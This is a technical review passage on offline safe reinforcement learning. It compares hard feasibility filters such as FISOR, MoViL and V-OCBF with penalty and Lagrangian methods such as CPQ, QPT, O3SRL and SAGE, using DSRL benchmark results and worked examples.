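Behaviour cloning imitates the actions in the log. The Constrained Decision Transformer is a sequence model that takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs. Constraints Penalized Q-learning assigns high costs to unsafe and out-of-distribution actions.

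FISOR's trade-off between reward and safety is clearest on the Bullet tasks, where its average reward was 0.39 against 0.63 for the Constrained Decision Transformer. But the Constrained Decision Transformer had a normalised cost of 2.09, about twice the limit. On MetaDrive, FISOR had both a higher reward and a lower cost. If we compare only the methods that passed a given task, FISOR had the highest reward on 20 of the 26 tasks.

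On a swimming task and one of the button tasks, FISOR passed with a policy that was safe but close to useless, because its reward was slightly below that of the worst run in the dataset. FISOR was trained for zero violations, but passing shows only that it kept its average cost below a small limit. Its normalised cost rounded to 0.00 on only seven tasks, and on one pushing task it was 0.89, an average cost of 8.9 per run.

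An ablation supports using the safety value to decide which states are feasible. When Zheng and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary cost value function, average reward over the eight Bullet tasks fell from 0.39 to −0.03 and average normalised cost rose from 0.10 to 1.12. Small errors in the cost value made many safe states look infeasible, and the policy ignored reward in those states. On one car task, reward dropped from 0.73 to −0.33.

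The treatment of infeasible states also matters. When the researchers set all weights there to zero, the policy learned no recovery behaviour, and normalised cost on one goal task rose from 0.33 to 5.46. Replacing the diffusion model with a simple Gaussian policy raised the cost from 0.33 to 2.82.

### Do strict limits favour FISOR?

The limits of 5 and 10 are half of DSRL's lowest standard limits. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the standard limits as 10, 20 and 40 for Bullet and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium. FISOR's training doesn't use the limit, so its policy is the same whether the limit is 5 or 40. A soft method can use a higher limit to get more reward, so strict limits favour FISOR in comparisons of reward.

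Strict cost limits explain less of the advantage in safety that Zheng and colleagues' method showed. In November 2026, Wang and Zhang ran a similar comparison on the 17 Bullet and MetaDrive tasks with a limit of 10, twice Zheng and colleagues' limit for those tasks. The Constrained Decision Transformer passed six tasks, the same number as under the stricter limit. Zheng and colleagues also varied the limit in three environments. Most of the soft methods were highly sensitive to it, and lowering it sometimes increased the final cost. Soft methods can therefore miss a limit whether or not it is strict.

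The looser limit did change the ranking by reward. LSPC, the method from *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach*, learns safety constraints in a compressed space of actions. It met a cost limit of 10 on five of the nine MetaDrive tasks and earned more reward than FISOR on all five. On one medium-difficulty road with sparse traffic, LSPC scored 0.97 and FISOR 0.43. A designer who can tolerate a cost of 10 per drive should prefer LSPC on that road. However, costs in MetaDrive represent collisions and driving off the road. If even one is unacceptable, a limit of 5 is far too loose, and the zero-violation objective is the right one even though FISOR doesn't quite achieve it. Brahmanage and Kumar offer a compromise by making the feasible set depend on how much of the cost limit remains.

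Wang and Zhang's tests are also a reason for caution about FISOR's perfect record. FISOR failed one of their 17 tasks, an easy road with dense traffic, with an average cost of 12.6 per run, compared with about 1.25 on the same task in the original tests. Both figures are averages over only three training runs, and a tenfold difference for the same method suggests that the details of training matter a great deal.

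### Where the learned boundary lies

Wang and Zhang object to how FISOR draws the boundary of the feasible set, because discounting can hide a distant violation. With labels of −1 for safe states and 25 for violations, the value of a state $k$ steps before an unavoidable violation is $26\gamma^k - 1$. If $\gamma = 0.99$, this value becomes negative at $k = 325$, and the state appears feasible. Even at much smaller $k$, the value is close enough to zero that an ordinary network error can change its sign. In the junction example, the expectile causes the opposite error and makes a feasible state look infeasible.

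Their method, Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), replaces the value function with a series of shrinking sets. The set $\mathcal{K}_0$ contains every state that breaks no limit now. Each later set keeps only the states from which some action is certain to lead into the set before it:

$$\mathcal{K}_{k+1} = \big\{\, s \in \mathcal{K}_k : \text{for some } a,\; P(s' \in \mathcal{K}_k \mid s,a) = 1 \,\big\}.$$

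$\mathcal{K}_k$ therefore contains the states from which the controller can stay safe for $k$ more steps. The car at 9 m belongs to $\mathcal{K}_{13}$ but not to $\mathcal{K}_{14}$. Under mild technical conditions, the sets shrink to exactly the feasible set as $k$ grows.

A network learns each set from logged data as a yes-or-no classification. A logged step counts as a success if it causes no violation and ends in the previous set. The network estimates the probability of success in each state, and this estimate is corrected using held-out data. A state stays in the set if its probability of success is at least 10%. The state at the junction would stay in the set if a tenth of the drivers turned right, whereas FISOR would need 74%.

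A mistakenly removed state cannot return, and its removal can cause the states that lead to it to be wrongly removed too. MoViL therefore keeps any recorded state followed by at least $k$ violation-free steps in the log. This is sound if the dynamics are deterministic, but if they are random, the recorded run may have avoided violations by luck. Wang and Zhang's proof that MoViL recovers the well-supported part of the feasible set also assumes deterministic dynamics, as well as small classification errors.

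One comparison tested MoViL and FISOR on a simulated car that steers around a circular obstacle at constant speed. The car's state has only three variables, so a grid calculation could provide the correct feasible set. After training on 200,000 logged steps, MoViL wrongly rejected 0.62% of the feasible states and FISOR rejected 5.52%. MoViL accepted 0.42% of the infeasible states, while FISOR accepted none. MoViL's boundary is more accurate overall, but accepting an infeasible state is the more dangerous mistake for a hard filter. If a single crash were catastrophic, FISOR's caution would justify rejecting more feasible states.

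### Logs without violations

Learning the feasible set this way assumes that the log contains violations. If it doesn't, every state is labelled −1, and FISOR's recursion returns −1 everywhere. The whole state space then appears feasible, and FISOR only maximises reward.

In May 2026, Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. FISOR then failed every task, with an average normalised cost of 10.70 at a cost limit of 10. Behaviour cloning also failed every task, though its average normalised cost was lower, at 4.44. Imitating only safe data was not enough because small departures from it led to states the log never covered.

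Their method, PROCO, generates the missing violations in a simulation:

1. A large language model reads a description of the task and its safety limit, then writes a cost function. Its instructions ask for a conservative one, which also labels states close to a violation as unsafe.
2. The researchers check the function against up to 100 recorded unsafe examples, all of which it should label unsafe. They also check that it condemns neither too many nor too few of the safe states. If it fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.
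3. A group of dynamics models learns from the log and simulates short runs from logged states, with noise added to the actions for variety. PROCO keeps only the runs that end in a violation.
4. FISOR's safety values train on the log and these runs together. Where the dynamics models disagree about the next state, the update uses the most dangerous prediction.

The simulated runs affect only the safety values, while the reward values and the policy train on real data. When Xue and colleagues used the simulated data for everything, safety remained good but reward fell sharply.

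Besides adding caution, the conservative cost function also allows shorter simulations, which limits the errors that build up in a dynamics model over a long run. If states near a wall count as unsafe, a car that can no longer stop reaches the unsafe region sooner, so a shorter simulation is enough to identify the problem.

With PROCO, FISOR passed 15 of the 17 tasks and its average normalised cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60. Its average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14, well below behaviour cloning's 0.36. Some of the lost reward had come from unsafe behaviour, but 0.14 is still close to the reward of the worst logged runs. PROCO also increased the number of tasks passed by two other methods, from two to eight for LSPC and from one to twelve for CAPS, which originally used a soft constraint.

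PROCO's benefit depends on how scarce violations are in the data. When the researchers put back a limited amount of unsafe data, PROCO remained much safer than plain FISOR. With all of it restored, PROCO still gave somewhat more safety but less reward. The method also depends on the language model. DeepSeek R1, one of the three they tried, produced less safe policies. The cost function also has to refer to meaningful quantities such as position or speed, and Xue and colleagues leave tasks with images to future work.

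### Checking actions at run time

Even with a good estimate of the feasible set, a designer must decide how to use it while the controller is running. FISOR builds the estimate into the policy and picks the safest of 16 candidate actions. Later methods rely more on explicit checks.

MoViL's policy simply imitates the highest-reward fifth of the low-cost runs in the log. A separate network estimates the probability that each proposed action leads to a state in the learned set. If the estimate is at least 0.99, the controller takes the action. Otherwise, it considers ten candidates and takes the one with the lowest predicted total cost. This fallback is a soft ranking, with no check that the chosen action is safe.

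MoViL passed all 17 of Wang and Zhang's tasks. On the Bullet tasks, its average reward was 0.56 and its normalised cost was 0.04, compared with 0.43 and 0.17 for FISOR. On MetaDrive, its reward was 0.58 and its cost was 0.03, compared with 0.40 and 0.38 for FISOR. MoViL therefore improved on FISOR in both reward and safety, but the comparison left out Safety-Gymnasium, where FISOR had its highest costs in the original tests.

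Keswani and colleagues kept FISOR's way of learning the safety values but changed the policy. They argue that FISOR's exponential weights magnify errors. If the errors in the estimated advantage are normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the temperature (the constant that divides the advantage), the variance of the weight is about 1.7 times the square of its mean. If the standard deviation is twice the temperature, the variance is about 54 times the square of the mean. In practice, FISOR caps its weights, which limits the variance but gives all the capped actions the same weight.

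The FOCAL method uses latent feasibility guidance instead. A network learns to compress each logged action into a short code, called a latent, and to turn codes back into actions. Training moves the resulting actions towards higher reward in feasible states and towards lower danger in infeasible ones, while keeping them close to the logged actions. At run time, FOCAL draws random codes and converts them into candidate actions. It draws from a wide range when the state is comfortably safe and from a narrow range near the boundary, where unusual actions are riskier. It then executes the candidate with the highest expected reward among those with $Q_h \le 0$, or the one with the lowest $Q_h$ if no candidate meets that condition.

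On 26 DSRL tasks with FISOR's cost limits, only FOCAL and FISOR passed every task. FOCAL's average reward was higher on Safety-Gymnasium (0.47 against 0.33) and Bullet (0.54 against 0.39). On MetaDrive, its reward was slightly lower (0.35 against 0.36) and its normalised cost was higher (0.70 against 0.25). FOCAL's clearest gain was in speed, as it took 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking task, whereas FISOR took about 18 because its diffusion model removes noise in several rounds.

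Keswani and colleagues caution that DSRL measures average cost per run, so passing does not show that a policy is safe at every step. They also found that FOCAL's safety values classified some unsafe actions as feasible. Averaging over training runs can also hide failures. On one goal task, FOCAL's normalised cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three training runs. Three costs between 0 and 1 cannot vary that much, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 1. The same is true of FISOR on another goal task, where its cost was 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.57.

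### A barrier function learned from the log

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, came closer to the hard filters of control theory. In December 2025 they presented a method that learns a barrier function from logged data and uses it to correct the actions of any controller. The barrier $B$ trains on the target $(1-\gamma)h(s) + \gamma\max\{h(s), B(s')\}$, with an expectile that leans towards the safest logged outcomes. At each step, the filter then solves

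$$\min_{a,\,\delta}\; \|a - a_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 + \lambda\delta^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla B(s)\cdot\big(\hat f_0(s) + \hat G(s)\,a\big) \le -\kappa B(s) + \delta,$$

where $\hat f_0$ and $\hat G$ are a dynamics model learned from the same log. The slack $\delta$ relaxes the constraint when no available action can meet it, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for doing so. Without the slack, the problem could have no solution and the controller would have no action to execute. The filter is therefore hard only as long as $\delta$ stays at zero, and Tayal and colleagues found that it stayed close to zero in their experiments.

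V-OCBF has no separate action-value function, so a lucky outcome can look like the result of a good action. This makes an extreme expectile $\tau$ risky. On a hopping robot, raising $\tau$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowered the reward from 770 to 527 and raised the cost from 0 to 0.27.

In the main test, a vehicle with three state variables had to avoid an obstacle. Behaviour cloning alone was safe in 48.9% of episodes. Adding the V-OCBF filter raised this to 98.3%, compared with 95.8% for FISOR, and the filtered controller also earned slightly more reward. The gap was wider in a boat task with a strong current, where V-OCBF was safe in 97.6% of episodes and FISOR in 85.8%. On five simulated walking, running and swimming robots, V-OCBF had the lowest violation rates of the methods tested. The vehicle's log came from random steering at 1,500 random starting points, so it covered far more actions than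 a log from careful drivers would. Even with this coverage, almost 2% of the vehicle's episodes were unsafe, and Tayal and colleagues state that the learned barrier is not a formally verified guarantee.

The paper also tests the filter by adding random noise to its actions. With noise of up to 20% of the control range, the share of safe episodes fell only from 98.3% to 97.9%. This is a narrower test of robustness to errors in the learned dynamics than the paper takes it to be, because random errors partly cancel out from one step to the next, while a wrong model tends to be wrong in the same direction. For the car braking from 10 m/s, random errors with a standard deviation of 1 m/s² at each step would typically shift the stopping point by about half a metre. Brakes that are always 1 m/s² weaker than expected would shift it by 2.5 m.

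A second test varied the dynamics model in the filter. With the true dynamics, 0.5% of the vehicle's episodes were unsafe, compared with 1.7% with the normal learned model, 3.0% with a model that had half the training and 3.7% with one that had a quarter. The paper points out that the drop in the safety rate is small, but violations more than doubled between the normal model and the least trained one. The barrier stayed the same throughout and came from a log of the same vehicle used in the test. If the brakes or the road had changed after the recording, the barrier would have been wrong as well.

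## The case for penalising violations instead

Even FISOR, MoViL and V-OCBF fall back on a soft choice when no action looks safe, because a rule that only rejects actions can leave none to execute. A penalty avoids this by giving every action a score. When the car is 9 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, no action passes a hard check, but a penalty on predicted overshoot still ranks full braking, which overshoots by 1 m, far above braking at 2.5 m/s², which overshoots by 11 m.

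A penalty can also let a policy accept a small violation in exchange for a large gain. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* measured the effect of loosening the cost limit from 5 to 40. On a task that rewards a simulated ball for moving fast within limits on speed and position, normalised reward rose from 0.25 to 0.53. If a violation means briefly exceeding a speed limit, a designer may well want that extra reward, which a filter that forbids every violation cannot provide.

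A penalty is also simpler because it needs no certified feasible set or backup policy, only a recorded cost for each logged step. The designer can replace every logged reward $r$ with $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is that cost and $\lambda$ is a weight, and run any offline learning algorithm on the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes adjusting $\lambda$ during training as often the most practical way to train a constrained policy.

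### Penalties and multipliers

A one-variable problem shows how the main kinds of penalty differ. Suppose a controller wants to bring $x$ as close to 2 as possible, but $x$ must not exceed 1:

$$\min_x\; (x-2)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le 1.$$

The answer is $x = 1$. A linear penalty of weight $w$ replaces the limit with a charge for exceeding it:

$$\min_x\; (x-2)^2 + w\,\max\{0,\; x-1\}.$$

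Above the limit, the slope of this function is $2(x-2) + w$, which is zero at $x = 2 - w/2$. A weight of 1 therefore gives $x = 1.5$, and a weight of 2 gives $x = 1$, which is the limit. Larger weights also give 1, because the penalty is already zero there and lowering $x$ further would not reduce it.

A quadratic penalty, $\rho\,\max\{0, x-1\}^2$, gives $x = 1 + 1/(1+\rho)$. A weight of 9 gives 1.1 and a weight of 99 gives 1.01, but no finite weight gives 1, because the penalty's slope is zero at the limit, where the objective still improves at a rate of 2.

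A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the same solution as the hard limit. The threshold weight, here 2, is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the objective would improve if the limit were looser. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that, for convex problems with at least one point strictly inside the limit, any weight above the multiplier gives exactly the solutions of the constrained problem.

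Lagrangian methods find the multiplier during training, so the designer need not know it beforehand. Write $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected total reward and cost of a policy, and $\ell$ for the cost limit. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$ with a step size $\eta$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_c(\pi) - \ell\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - \ell)\big\}.$$

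The multiplier rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the example, if $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\eta = 1$, the first four values of $x$ are 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, and $\lambda$ approaches 2.

Unlike an exact penalty, the Lagrangian term rewards staying below the limit, so its multiplier has to be set to the right value, whereas any large enough weight works for an exact penalty. For example, a multiplier of 3 gives $x = 0.5$, which is more cautious than necessary, but a linear penalty of weight 3 still gives $x = 1$.

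### Soft constraints in predictive control

Exact penalties matter most in model predictive control. At each step, such a controller uses a dynamics model to plan a short sequence of actions, executes the first one and plans again. A disturbance or a modelling error can push the machine into a state from which no plan satisfies every limit. *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC* (Wu and Braatz, 2024) points out that a controller with hard limits then returns no action, so the machine runs without feedback just when it needs correcting. Most implementations therefore soften the limits on the state and penalise violations, according to *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022).

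With an exact penalty whose weight exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier, the soft controller chooses the same actions as the hard one whenever the hard problem has a solution. It breaks a limit only when it has no alternative, and it still returns a sensible action in that case. This is probably the best argument for soft constraints.

Choosing the weight is difficult because the multiplier changes with the state and nobody knows it in advance. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, proposed computing a sufficient weight by solving a series of linear programs. Wu and Braatz consider this too complicated for everyday use and recommend tuning the weight like any other setting. They also give each limit its own weight. The actuators' physical limits get the largest weights, since a plan that requires more braking than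 the car can provide is useless.

Many controllers use a quadratic penalty and so lose exactness. V-OCBF, for example, has a quadratic slack term, so it slightly violates its constraint whenever the constraint changes the proposed action, even if some action would satisfy the constraint fully.

Soft constraints can also handle disturbances of unlimited size, which may leave a perfect filter with no safe actions. Köhler and Zeilinger let the plan start from a state other than the measured one and penalise the difference. Their controller stays stable under such disturbances, and the total constraint violation is bounded.

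### Why exactness may fail in learning

The theorem on exact penalties assumes a convex problem, whose objective cannot have separate valleys. Convexity is not guaranteed when the policy is a neural network. Suppose the objective in the example had a second, narrow valley that reached −20 at $x = 5$. With a linear penalty of weight 3, the total would be −20 + 12 = −8 at $x = 5$ and 1 at $x = 1$. The best point would then break the limit, even though 3 exceeds the old threshold of 2. A large enough weight would make $x = 1$ the best point again, but a learner that moves in small downhill steps could still get stuck in the second valley.

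*CSPO* (2026) notes that large penalty weights make the learning signal noisier and can lead to overly cautious policies. A learner also has to estimate from samples how far the policy exceeds the limit and how changing the policy would affect that excess. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) explains that combining the two estimates generally introduces a bias.

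The problem becomes convex again if the controller may pick a policy at random before each run. The expected reward and cost of this mixture are weighted averages over its policies, so the problem is linear in the weights. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses this to prove that its method approaches the best mixture, to within the error of the underlying offline learner. However, a mixture can satisfy a limit on average cost even if one run in ten uses a policy that far exceeds it. The proof also does not cover the version used in the experiments, which keeps only the last policy to save memory.

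### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

The obvious offline design uses one multiplier for the cost limit and another for the distance from the behaviour policy. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed why this tends to fail. If the log contains unsafe behaviour, staying close to the behaviour policy may break the cost limit. In their tests of one such method, the two multipliers rose alternately until they outweighed the reward. Training only on safe runs removes the conflict but discards high-reward actions.

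Their own method, CPQ, works in three steps:

1. It raises the estimated cost of actions unlike those in the log until the estimates exceed the cost limit. A network trained on the logged actions identifies the unfamiliar ones.
2. It learns reward values that ignore any future reward following an action whose estimated cost is over the limit. The training target is $r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbb{1}(Q_c(s',a') \le \ell)\,Q_r(s',a')\big]$.
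3. It trains the policy to maximise these reward values, again counting actions over the limit as worth zero.

CPQ is less soft than its name suggests, because it sets an action's value to zero even if the action only slightly exceeds the limit, and applies no penalty below the limit. Zero works as a penalty only because the method assumes that rewards are never negative. If every action earned a negative reward, the forbidden actions would have the highest values.

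Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated walking and running robots, with joint torque as the cost. Half of each log came from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe policy with high reward. CPQ kept within the cost limit and got more reward than the methods with multipliers. It sometimes stayed further below the limit than necessary because it misclassified ordinary logged actions as unfamiliar.

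CPQ performed poorly on the broader DSRL benchmark. In the 2024 tests of FISOR, CPQ's average cost on Safety-Gymnasium was more than ten times the limit.

### Recent results on DSRL

Newer penalty methods do much better. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a sequence model, QPT, that predicts actions from recent history and from targets for reward and cost. They trained it to minimise

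$$L_{\text{imitation}} - \alpha_1\, Q_r + \alpha_2\, Q_c,$$

where $L_{\text{imitation}}$ measures the distance from the logged actions, and $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the estimated future reward and cost of the model's own actions. At run time, QPT generates several candidates and discards those whose predicted cost exceeds the target. It takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward, so it contains a cut-off as well as a penalty.

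The table gives average reward and then average normalised cost from Hu and colleagues' results on all 38 DSRL tasks, at a cost limit of 10. BCQ-Lagrangian combines an offline learner with an adaptive multiplier.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPT | 0.42 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.84 | 38 |
| Behaviour cloning on safe runs | 0.36 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.13 | 37 |
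| FISOR | 0.31 / 2.01 | 0.42 / 0.14 | 0.49 / 0.20 | 33 |
| CPQ | 0.24 / 3.45 | 0.39 / 0.29 | −0.05 / 0.10 | 27 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.40 / 6.70 | 0.60 / 1.54 | 0.29 / 0.64 | 15 |

QPT passed every task and had the highest average reward of these five methods in each suite. The Constrained Decision Transformer had a higher average reward on Safety-Gymnasium (0.51), but its average cost there was 2.73 times the limit. Imitating safe runs was enough to pass 37 tasks, so a cost limit of 10 is not very demanding, and QPT's advantage over imitation is mainly higher reward. On MetaDrive, QPT's reward was about twice that of imitation. On two tasks where a car has to press buttons, QPT's reward was below that of the worst logged run.

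Hu and colleagues also selected results in a way that makes the methods look better than they are. For each method, they reported the configuration with the highest reward among those that passed. Choosing it requires test runs in the simulator, which a designer with only a log can't do. This selection may also be why so many of QPT's costs are just under the limit.

O3SRL, the method in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapts its multiplier $\lambda$ without testing the policy. It replaces each logged reward with $r - \lambda\,(c - (1-\gamma)\,\ell)$, which spreads the cost limit $\ell$ evenly over the run. A bandit algorithm tries five values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 5, and gradually favours higher values when the policy's estimated cost is above the limit and lower values when it is below.

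At a strict cost limit of 5, O3SRL, a soft method, passed all eight Bullet tasks with an average reward of 0.51. FISOR, a hard method, passed six with an average of 0.37. This is the best evidence that a soft method can compete where hard methods should have the advantage. One of O3SRL's passes is doubtful, though. Its normalised cost on a drone task averaged 0.68 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.18, so one run must have cost about twice the limit.

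In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model to imitate the log, then train a simpler, faster policy and penalise it for departing from the diffusion model. While the estimated cost is comfortably below the limit, training aims only to increase reward, and while it is well above, training aims only to reduce cost. In between, the method averages the update for reward and the update for cost. If the two conflict, it first removes from each the part that works against the other. The method can also use a multiplier but does not require one.

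The method passed all four velocity tasks that Guo and colleagues tried at a cost limit of 10, with an average reward of 0.79 and an average normalised cost of 0.50. They also prove that the policy's expected cost can exceed the behaviour policy's by at most an amount that depends on the distance between the two policies. The bound is too loose to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum cost of 1 per step, a distance of only 0.0001 allows 141 units of extra cost, but no policy can incur more than 100.

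The same velocity tasks show how much the baselines depend on their settings. The Constrained Decision Transformer failed all four when Guo and colleagues ran it with default settings, but passed all four at the same cost limit when Hu and colleagues ran it and reported results from the best configuration.

### Rare failures behind a good average

A method can pass every DSRL task and still have some runs with very high cost. One measure of these is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. The earlier example policy had a cost of 50 in one run out of ten and zero in the rest, so its average cost is 5 but its CVaR over the worst tenth is 50.

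Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs (the CVaR) was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. But in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the average cost across all runs was also over the limit, so checking the average would have caught the problem. Only Constrained Policy Optimization on one task was safe on average but unsafe in the tail, with an average cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139.

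Supporters of penalties usually reply that the penalty should target the bad runs directly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the probability that a run's cost exceeds a threshold, using only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a tenth of runs can cost $\mu + 3\sigma$ or more. For the policy that costs 50 in one run out of ten, $\mu$ is 5 and $\sigma$ is 15, so $\mu + 3\sigma$ is 50, and the method would reject the policy if the threshold were below 50.

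Stricter constraints worked for Tetteh and Fleming on some tasks and failed on others. They tried four kinds on a navigation task crowded with hazards, including two that penalised or tracked CVaR. Tightening the constraints cut reward to almost nothing but left CVaR at about 130 or higher. On two tasks where a robot runs or hops under a speed limit, CVaR came within the limit without a collapse in reward. Even an ordinary multiplier was enough there when trained with a lower cost limit. Their explanation is that a penalty can control the worst runs only if the policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding.

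One of the four failed approaches used feasibility much as FISOR does, learning a safety value and pursuing reward only in states that looked feasible. The worst runs are therefore not limited to methods that penalise average cost. However, the policies learned by trial and had no filter at run time, so the result is weak evidence about a filter based on known physics.

Risk measures are harder to use offline because estimating the worst tenth of runs requires data on high-cost runs, and many logs contain few of them. *BCPPO* (2026) trains several cost estimators on different random samples and adds a penalty where they disagree. Disagreement shows which cost estimates depend heavily on the training sample, but the paper does not treat it as a probability of failure.

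### Setting the weight

A fixed penalty requires choosing how heavily to weigh harm against reward, and the right weight varies greatly between tasks. Tetteh and Fleming used multipliers of about 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation and 20 to 30 for running because the rewards had different scales. Hu and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing each weight by the average size of the value it multiplies, but results still depend on the remaining setting. On a hopping robot, adding only the cost penalty to QPT's training lowered normalised cost from 0.65 to 0.22, but also cut reward from 0.54 to 0.15.

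Adaptive multipliers replace the weight with a step size, which can be just as troublesome. In the worked example, a step size of 1 converges smoothly, but a step size of 4 makes $\lambda$ alternate forever between 0 and 4, and $x$ between 2 and 0. The average of $x$ is 1, so the limit holds on average, but neither value is right. A method that keeps only its last policy could stop at either one.

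In real training, the policy also changes only a little between updates of the multiplier. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) lists the default settings of three widely used implementations, in which the multiplier's step size is 117 to 167 times the policy's. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a remedy from control engineering. The multiplier also responds to the size of the current violation, which damps the oscillation, and to its trend, so it can rise before the policy breaks the limit.

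O3SRL's results suggest that the multiplier may not need to be as precise as these difficulties imply. With only two possible multipliers, 0 and 5, it still passed all six tasks in that test, with slightly lower rewards. In FISOR's tests, however, most soft methods were highly sensitive to the cost limit. Some newer methods avoid the exchange rate between reward and danger. FOCAL never trains on both in the same logged step, so the two need no common scale, as Keswani and colleagues explain. Each must still be weighted against imitation.

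### Errors in the cost estimate

Offline learning removes a safeguard that multipliers normally have. In the three implementations listed in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, the policy learns from an estimated cost, but the multiplier responds to the cost measured in actual runs. If the estimate is too low, the measured cost stays over the limit and the multiplier keeps rising until the policy changes. Offline learning has only a log, so there are no new runs in which to measure the cost.

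Some algorithms that reuse old data use the learned estimate for both purposes, as in the standard version that *SGPC* (2026) describes, so an error in the estimate directly affects the result. Suppose the estimate of $x - 1$ in the worked example is always 0.2 too low. The multiplier stops rising when the estimate reaches zero, which happens at $x = 1.2$, and further training does not correct this. An estimate that is too high by the same amount gives $x = 0.8$ and loses reward. Hu and colleagues make the same objection to multipliers in offline learning, where incomplete data makes such biases common.

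The policy can also make the error worse, because it favours actions with low estimated cost. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case where the true cost had to lie between 0 and 100, but the estimate fell to about −800 and the reward collapsed. Keeping the estimate at or above zero fixed that failure, but it does not help when a dangerous action's cost is estimated at 5 instead of 50.

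The usual defence is to overestimate the cost deliberately. Guo and colleagues train several cost estimators and use their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation, while other methods penalise uncertainty in the dynamics model. But too much pessimism causes problems. Xu and colleagues found that the inflated costs in CPQ spread to ordinary actions near the edge of the data and worked poorly with a multiplier, so they used a threshold instead.

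Learned feasible sets also contain estimation errors, and errors in FOCAL's safety values let some unsafe actions through. But an error in one state's safety value mainly affects nearby states and those that lead to that state. A multiplier is a single number for the whole task, so overestimating violations at one junction makes the controller more cautious on every road.

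## Methods that combine a cut-off with a penalty

A cut-off is an extreme case of a penalty. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) treats the requirement that a plan obey the dynamics as a penalty that goes to infinity, so no amount of reward can make up for a violation. A designer can therefore use a penalty that rises gently at first and becomes infinite beyond some threshold. Several methods already described combine the two. FISOR, for example, rejects unsafe actions inside the feasible set but only ranks actions outside it, and predictive controllers soften hard limits with slack variables. Two methods from 2026 are built mainly around this combination. SAGE filters whole plans before ranking them with a penalty, while budget-conditioned reachability uses a cut-off to enforce a limit on average cost.

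### How SAGE scores a plan

Many diffusion planners sample a batch of plans, estimate each plan's future reward with a learned value model, and carry out the first action of the plan with the highest estimate before planning again. Sampling more plans makes it more likely that one of them is impossible but has a greatly overestimated value. Lu and colleagues show this in a maze with 500 sampled plans, where choosing by value alone can select a path through a wall.

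SAGE (Self-supervised Action Gating with Energies) adds a second score and leaves the planner and the value model unchanged. It trains on the log in two stages:

1. An encoder learns to turn each state into a latent of 256 numbers. Training hides parts of a sequence of 16 states and rewards latents from which a network can predict the states up to five steps later.
2. With the encoder fixed, a second network $g$ learns to predict the next latent from the current latent and the action. An extra training term stops it from ignoring the action, by penalising predictions that stay accurate when actions from elsewhere in the log replace the true ones.

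The energy of plan $i$ is the average prediction error over its first $K$ steps, where $z_k$ is the latent of the $k$-th planned state and $a_k$ is the action:

$$E_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| g(z_k, a_k) - z_{k+1} \big\|_1 .$$

A low energy means that the planned states follow from the planned actions much as they do in the log. SAGE averages over $K = 10$ steps of each 32-step plan, because prediction errors build up over longer stretches and a longer average can make a brief violation harder to detect. For example, one impossible step with an error of 3 adds 0.3 to the average over 10 steps, but only 0.15 over 20.

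Lu and colleagues tested the energy by shuffling the actions in short stretches of logged runs. A shuffled step had a higher energy than an untouched one 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of task. In a similar test, SAGE averaged 98%, compared with 88% for an ordinary network that predicts states directly. The comparison may favour SAGE slightly because its training also used mismatched actions, though the term that used them had an effect only in the first ten training steps.

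### Filtering before ranking

SAGE discards the plans with the highest energy. Among the rest, it picks the plan with the highest $J_i - \lambda E_i$, where $J_i$ is the plan's value, $E_i$ is its energy, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight.

| Plan | Value | Energy | Value minus 5 × energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
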